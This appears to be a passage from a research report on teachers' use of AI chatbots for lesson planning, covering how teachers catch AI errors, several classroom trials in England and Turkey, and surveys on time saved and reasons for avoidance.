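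Participants' use of AI and their agreement that it was a threat both rose, and Lademann and colleagues suggest that teachers may have become better at assessing the risks. Participants' answers about the threat also became more varied, with the standard deviation doubling from 0.57 to 1.14, so some probably became much more worried while others did not. The study had no control group, and its participants were volunteers.

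The researchers did not test whether participants could find errors in AI-written material. The knowledge test covered AI in general, and one of its ethics questions was about predictive policing. A teacher could do well on it and still miss a wrong answer in a quiz. If the course increased teachers' use of AI but not their ability to catch its mistakes, more mistakes would reach pupils. The researchers could have measured that ability by giving teachers a lesson plan with deliberate errors before the course and a different one afterwards, then counting how many errors the teachers found and how many correct items they wrongly changed.

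Research on automation suggests that such training should let people experience the errors they will have to catch. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a simulated industrial process with an automatic system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the alarm missed, while others only heard that failures might occur. The first group later monitored the alarm function better and overlooked fewer faults. But they were no better at checking the system's diagnoses, and they followed wrong ones as often as the others did.

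If the same is true of teachers, a workshop on chatbots' invented dates might make them look up dates without making them more careful about worked solutions or missing topics. Training would need to include examples of each kind of error. But Bahner and colleagues' study had a small sample, so it could have missed a modest benefit for diagnoses.

### Thinking before reading the answer

Designers can also make software prompt users to think before they accept its answer, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. *VArify* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as delaying the answer, asking for the user's own judgement first, or prompting the user to consider risks and alternatives. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites an experiment in which making people engage with a task before they saw the AI's answer reduced over-reliance but took more effort. Yan's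 trainee teachers likewise followed fewer misleading recommendations when they made their own choice first.

The history teacher could write the objectives first, as the teachers in Punjab preferred to do, or note the answers she expects before opening the chatbot's answer key. If her answer differs from the chatbot's, she knows which item to look up. Writing the whole lesson first would remove the reason for using the chatbot. Noting her own answers won't help her check when the town's station opened if she has no idea of the date. *VArify* points out that these prompts encourage people to think but don't show them where the error is.

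A more structured planning tool can improve lesson plans without improving how they are checked. In *LessonPlanner*, Fan, Wang and Chen (2024) built a program that organises AI-written content around nine stages of teaching, from gaining pupils' attention to helping them remember what they learned. Twelve university students acted as teachers and planned lessons with both this program and an ordinary ChatGPT interface. With the program, they produced better plans and found the work easier. They could also ask the model to explain any passage, but this was not an independent check because the same model had written the passage.

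### Putting the textbook beside the answer

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easier or the consequences clearer. In other experiments, cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, explanations increased reliance whether or not the AI was right. An explanation can do harm if it makes an answer more convincing without making errors easier to find.

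Farooq and colleagues propose that planning tools ask for the textbook and chapter before writing anything, then show each question beside the passage it draws on. They haven't tested this, but the worked example suggests how much it could help. Suppose a missed error wastes 20 minutes and the display cuts each check from 30 seconds to six. Checking would then save time at any error rate above 0.6%, and the quiz would take up 6.6 minutes in total.

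By contrast, if checks still took 30 seconds but the error rate were halved to 2.5%, checking would no longer be worthwhile. The time lost on the quiz would be 9 minutes, and an average of 0.30 errors would reach the class instead of 0.12. *Counting the Bandages* predicts more generally that easier checking reduces both the time spent and the errors that get through, while greater accuracy mainly saves time.

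The passage has to be the right one, and the teacher has to read it. The European broadcasters found that chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't support what they say, and *VArify* cites a study in which even experts trusted wrong answers too much when they came with a helpful-looking diagram. A textbook passage could have the same effect on a teacher who assumes it supports the answer without reading it. Long lists of sources also take time to read, which defeats the purpose.

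Other displays may have no effect. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* describes an experiment in which programmers did not change their behaviour when the software highlighted words according to the probability the model had assigned them. A teacher needs to know which answers to compare with the textbook, and highlighting a rare word in a correct sentence would distract from that.

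### Checking once for many teachers

If many teachers use the same plan, one of them can check it for all. Suppose 50 teachers will use the 12-item quiz, and each class would lose 20 minutes to a missed error. Spending half a minute checking an item then saves time overall if the error rate is above 0.06%, compared with 3% for a single class. A reviewer could reasonably spend far longer on each item than any one teacher could.

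*Shiksha Copilot* (2025) describes a system in government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka in which reviewers, called curators, correct AI-generated lesson plans before teachers adapt them for their own classes. The project kept the original and corrected versions of each plan and logged the teachers' later edits. These records are more useful than a log of one teacher's edits because they show what the curators thought was wrong with the drafts.

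Curators can review only a limited number of plans. They produced fewer in Kannada than in English, although all the teachers taught in Kannada and used the Kannada plans more. When no Kannada plan was available, teachers used an English one. Teachers could also ask two chatbots questions, but nobody could review the answers in advance. A curator in an office can check a plan against the textbook but can't know that one class missed last week's lesson.

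In most schools, the available reviewer is a colleague. One teacher in Punjab, who coordinates other teachers at a charity-run school, reviews their AI-assisted work. The benefit of a second check depends on how many errors the first one missed. If the history teacher has already checked her quiz, about 1% of its items are still wrong. If a missed error wastes 20 minutes, a colleague who also finds 80% of errors would save an average of 0.16 minutes per item, which is less than the half-minute the check takes. If a missed error wastes 100 minutes, the saving is 0.8 minutes per item and the second check is worthwhile.

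Even that assumes the colleague doesn't miss the same errors. Two history teachers may both know the national dates but not the local ones. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking. In Skitka's flight simulation, people working in pairs made as many errors as people working alone. A colleague who knows the town's history and checks only the local questions would probably help more than one who rereads the whole quiz.

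Farooq and colleagues recommend that education departments count checking as part of teachers' workload. In the worked example, generating the quiz takes three minutes and checking it takes six, so a school that scheduled time only for generating it would give teachers a third of the time they need.

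## Do teachers who avoid or give up chatbots lose anything by it?

Many teachers who avoid or give up chatbots probably lose some time. In two randomised trials in England, teachers in the AI groups spent less time preparing lessons than the comparison groups, 31% less in one trial and 24% less in the other, and reviewers found no loss of quality in their materials. But teachers in both trials used the AI tool for only a minority of their lessons, and used it less as the weeks went by. In a third trial, in Turkey, students found their courses less interesting when their teachers had an AI tool.

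### When avoidance counts as disuse

We can call a teacher's avoidance disuse only if we can show that the chatbot would have helped her with the task, after accounting for checking and any extra mistakes that reach the class. That depends on how long her usual method takes, which in many schools isn't long. The history teacher in the earlier example needed 30 minutes to write a quiz by hand and 11.4 with a chatbot, counting checks and missed errors. If she already has last year's quiz and needs five minutes to update it, using the chatbot would take her over six minutes longer. A survey would put her in the same group as a colleague who writes every quiz by hand because he has heard that AI makes things up.

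### Why some teachers don't use AI

Teacher Tapp's poll of English teachers in November and December 2025 asked non-users for their reasons. Wespieser reports that 56% cited the reliability of the information and 35% believed AI would save no time because they would have to check its output. Only 19% said they lacked confidence in learning to use it. Many gave reasons unrelated to their own planning: 46% worried about pupils relying on AI too much, 24% cited data protection, and 46% cited cheating and plagiarism, which a more accurate chatbot would not reduce.

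In the second Czech survey, 36.1% gave distrust as a reason for not using AI. That survey reached only about 31 non-users, so the figure is probably based on very few people.

Teachers who have never used AI for schoolwork can't have tested its reliability on their own lessons. Some may have tried a chatbot at home, but others must be going by what they've heard from colleagues or read in newspapers. Neither survey had a question about which chatbot the teachers had in mind or when they last saw it make a mistake, so we can't tell how many of these opinions are out of date.

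Experienced users also complain about checking. Stomp's *How do we know AI is making a difference for teachers* quotes Singapore teachers on the "verification tax", the time they spend checking AI's work, and one science teacher thought AI took more time than it saved. Singapore's teachers are among the world's heaviest users of AI, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the complaint. A trial can test it by comparing total preparation time, including checking.

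### The two English trials

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools, paid for both, and the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) evaluated them.

| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Summer 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
| Teachers | 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools | 464 primary teachers in 108 schools |
| Pupils' ages | 11 to 13 | 7 to 11 |
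| Comparison group | No generative AI | Any AI tool except Aila |
| Weekly preparation, AI group | 56.2 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Weekly preparation, comparison group | 81.5 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Lessons planned with the tool | About a third | About 7% |

Only the ChatGPT trial compared AI with no AI. Teachers in the Aila trial's comparison group could use ChatGPT or anything else they liked, so the result shows only what teachers lose by avoiding Aila. The ChatGPT trial is older and its model is long out of date, but it gives better evidence about teachers who avoid chatbots altogether.

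### Science lessons with ChatGPT

The trial reported in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) ran for ten weeks and randomised schools rather than individual teachers. The ChatGPT group had 129 teachers from 34 schools, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT*. They received an online guide to the chatbot and could use it as much or as little as they wanted. All the teachers in the trial kept a weekly diary of their preparation time for these science classes. The main comparison covered weeks six to ten, after the ChatGPT group had had time to learn to use the chatbot.

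The saving of 25.3 minutes a week is large given how little teachers used ChatGPT. Poet and Aston report in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that the average teacher taught these classes for about five hours a week. If each lesson lasted an hour, teachers used ChatGPT for fewer than two lessons a week, usually for a single activity such as a quiz. ChatGPT would then have to save about 15 minutes on each of those lessons, but the comparison group spent only about 16 minutes preparing an average lesson. Teachers may have kept ChatGPT for the lessons that needed the most work. They also knew which group they were in, and those who expected ChatGPT to save time may have recorded less preparation time.

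Checking a quiz is part of preparing it, so the diaries should include the time teachers spent checking. But the diaries couldn't show whether teachers had skipped worthwhile checks. Skipping them would have made the saving look bigger.

There is less evidence on quality. In *History with HAL 9000*, Miller describes how five science teachers ranked 30 sets of lesson materials, 15 from each group, without knowing which ones had involved ChatGPT. They considered clarity, how well the activities engaged pupils and checked their understanding, suitability for the class, and the quality and accuracy of the science. They found no evidence of a difference between the groups.

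With so few materials, the researchers could have missed a fairly large difference. When a standard test compares two groups of 15, the result is statistically significant only if one group's materials rank about six places higher on average in a list of all 30. Teachers also chose which materials to send in, and presumably sent their better ones.

The panel judged what teachers had finally used in class, after any corrections. In three cases it questioned the accuracy of the science, so the evaluators went back to the ChatGPT transcripts and found no inaccuracies. That is reassuring about those three cases, but it doesn't establish an error rate, because nobody checked every statement in every transcript.

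### How Aila uses Oak's lessons

Aila is an AI lesson assistant from Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of free teaching resources. A teacher chooses a year group, subject and topic. Aila proposes a learning objective based on England's National Curriculum, followed by activities, and the teacher refines the plan in Aila or on her own. Oak National Academy designed it to ask for her agreement at each stage instead of producing a whole lesson at once. She can ask for a section to be harder or more detailed, or type her own request.

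Aila draws where it can on thousands of lessons written by subject specialists and checked by Oak National Academy. One teacher told Oak that this was why she trusted it. Aila's use of these lessons is a sensible reason to expect fewer mismatches with the curriculum, but the model still writes new text and can misstate a good source. It also has less checked material to draw on when Oak has no suitable lesson.

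The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that the Aila group spent 76% as much time on preparation as the comparison group, saving about 49 minutes a week. Independent teachers who assessed samples of the materials rated the Aila group's no worse. Like the ranking in the ChatGPT trial, their assessment doesn't provide an error rate.

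Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, attribute the entire saving to the 7% of lessons that teachers planned with Aila. For a primary teacher who gives 25 lessons a week, Aila would have helped with fewer than two and saved about 28 minutes on each, although the comparison group spent only eight minutes preparing an average lesson. A saving that large is possible if teachers used Aila for lessons they had to plan from scratch.

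The trial's rules may also have contributed. Both groups agreed not to look for new resources on Oak's website, a common source of ready-made lessons in England. The Aila group could still get some of that material through Aila, while the comparison group had to find material elsewhere or write it. Some of the 49 minutes might therefore come from access to Oak's lessons, which teachers outside the trial can download without AI.

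### Why teachers used the tools less over time

Teachers used the tools less as each trial went on. In the Aila group, 81% of teachers tried the tool at least once, but fewer than one in five felt it had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning.

Teachers who used Aila more saved more time, but this doesn't show whether those who used it less would have saved time by using it more. We would see the same pattern if lighter users were neglecting a helpful tool or if everyone were choosing sensibly. For example, a teacher who finds that Aila saves her half an hour may sensibly keep using it, while one who finds that it saves her nothing goes back to her old plans.

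There is better evidence that the tools didn't suit much of the work. Aila is mainly for planning from scratch, and the Education Endowment Foundation suggests that more experienced teachers preferred to modify plans they already had. NFER (2025) admitted only teachers who expected to create at least some resources from scratch. Teachers with a complete set of ready-made lessons couldn't take part and would presumably have needed Aila even less. Oak never expected teachers to use Aila for every lesson.

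NFER's *Using ChatGPT in lesson preparation* says that the science teachers who used ChatGPT less did so mainly because their departments had resources ready and because the free version at the time couldn't produce images. Seven of the nine case-study schools that Miller mentions planned centrally, with slides and worksheets for every lesson.

Teachers who give up one AI tool may still use another, and many in the Aila trial preferred other AI tools. In the ChatGPT trial, 78% of the ChatGPT group said they would keep using it, typically for only some lessons. The 31% saving comes from the second half of that trial, when the group used ChatGPT less than in the first half. They may have kept only the uses that helped.

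As far as anyone can tell from averages, then, poor fit and sensible choice explain more of the decline than disuse does. To separate the three, researchers could ask teachers each week which lessons already had a usable plan, then randomly pick which of the remaining lessons they should plan with AI. Disuse would mean that AI saved time on lessons teachers would have chosen to plan without it.

A reasonable decision to avoid chatbots can also go out of date. A science teacher who gave up on ChatGPT in July 2024 because it couldn't draw a diagram had a good reason at the time. By February 2025, free users had limited access to models that could generate images. If she hasn't tried a chatbot since she gave up, her avoidance may have become disuse even though her opinion hasn't changed.

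### New teachers gain most

Both trials found larger time savings among teachers who were less sure of their subject, and the Aila trial also found them among newer teachers. These teachers have fewer old lessons to reuse, so planning the usual way takes them longer. But Poet and Aston point out that checking may be more work for them, and the experiments on judging chatbot answers suggest they will catch fewer mistakes.

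Teachers who check chatbots' work poorly don't necessarily have reason to avoid them, because they may also make more mistakes without one. Suppose the history teacher is covering a geography lesson, and a chatbot gets 5% of quiz items wrong in every subject.

| | History, her own subject | Geography, as cover |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong items when she writes from memory | 1% | 8% |
| Share of the chatbot's errors she catches | 80% | 25% |
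| Wrong items left in the chatbot's quiz | 1% | 3.75% |

With these invented figures, the chatbot saves her time in history but doesn't make the quiz more accurate. In geography it halves the mistakes in her quiz, although she misses most of the ones it makes. If she would otherwise have written the geography questions from a textbook and got 1% wrong, the chatbot would make her quiz less accurate. Neither trial compared error rates for new and experienced teachers, so we don't know which case is more typical.

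The Education Endowment Foundation also warns that a tool that takes over all lesson planning could affect teachers' expertise. New teachers have the most expertise still to gain. Ten weeks is too short to see whether the teachers who saved the most time also learned the least about planning.

### Lessons that students found less interesting

Teachers can also lose something by using chatbot material, even when it contains no mistakes. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave teachers in a chain of Turkish schools a chatbot built for teaching and measured the effect on their students. The study ran for ten weeks in spring 2025, according to Barshay (2026) in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*.

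The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools. publicanpolicy, in *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, explains that the researchers assigned whole subject departments to one of three groups because colleagues in a department often share materials. One group carried on as usual. Another got an hour's training and a chatbot with access to official curriculum materials. The third got the same, plus emails that reported on the teachers' use of the chatbot and encouraged them to use it more.

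Students whose teachers had the chatbot rated their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The drop was larger when the teacher had already used AI heavily.

Exam results did not change on average, but they fell among students of lower-performing teachers, meaning those whose classes had been doing worse than others in the same department. Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, reports declines of 0.129 standard deviations in achievement and 0.183 in confidence. Students of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm. However, many exam scores were near the maximum, and a student well above the level an exam can measure may get worse or better without any change in her mark. This could partly explain the contrast between weaker and stronger teachers.

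Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the chatbot's output as a first draft and weaker ones use it as it is, but the researchers didn't observe lessons or examine the materials. They found that the median conversation contained only two requests from the teacher, though teachers may have edited the output elsewhere. Science teachers in the English trial also rarely refined their requests, and the panel didn't rate their materials lower.

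For the same reason, the trial can't show that the materials were accurate. Sungu attributes the fall in motivation to material that is technically adequate but lacks the teacher's personal voice and becomes boring when every lesson sounds alike. If he is right, removing every factual error, though worthwhile, would not restore motivation.

The trial compared one chatbot with whatever teachers would otherwise have done, which for some included using other AI tools. It also did not measure motivation at the start. Random assignment makes a large initial difference between the groups unlikely, but with only 85 department teams, a small one could have arisen by chance.

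The English results don't contradict the Turkish ones, because neither English trial measured what pupils learned or how they felt about the lessons. The science panel considered whether activities would engage pupils, but it judged them on paper and was told not to imagine how the teacher would deliver them. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes the next English trial, a study of colleges between February and May 2027 that will include lesson observations as well as diaries and materials.

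Teachers in the Turkish trial became, on average, no more or less likely to think that AI helps students learn. But those who had used AI more beforehand became more pessimistic, and those who had used it less became more optimistic. The heavier users had some reason to, since their students lost the most motivation. The lighter users' optimism is harder to justify, because average exam scores hadn't risen. Some of them may have found the chatbot more useful than they expected from its reputation.

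### Saved time and shorter hours

Teachers who save time on planning often spend it on other work. In *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*, Kenney reports a YouGov poll of 1,033 teachers for the education technology show Bett, published in August 2026. Among those who used AI, 51% said it had eased their workload, 40% said it had made no difference and 9% said it had added to it. As a result of using AI, 35% worked fewer hours, 55% worked the same hours and 4% worked more.

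Regular users most often say they save one or two hours a week, which is more than either trial found. They may use AI for more tasks than the trials covered, such as reports and letters to parents. They may also overestimate the saving when they rely on memory. At the start of the ChatGPT trial, teachers said they spent about two hours a week preparing the relevant science lessons, but the comparison group later recorded an average of 81.5 minutes in their diaries. End-of-year exams could explain some of that difference. The diaries are still better evidence, because teachers filled them in every week and the trial had a comparison group.

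Saving time can help teachers even if their working week stays the same length. Teachers in the ChatGPT trial spent the saved time on other planning, marking and administration, which they would otherwise have had to fit in somewhere. A teacher who avoids chatbots may therefore work the same hours as her colleagues and have a little more marking left to do.

The share of teachers who expect to use AI more over the coming year has also fallen, from 68% in the previous year's Bett poll to 47% in 2026. Some teachers may already use it for everything they think it does well.

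Older teachers were less likely to say that AI had shortened their working hours (26% of over-55s, compared with 41% of under-35s). The trials would lead us to expect this, since a teacher with 30 years of tested lessons has less planning time left to save.
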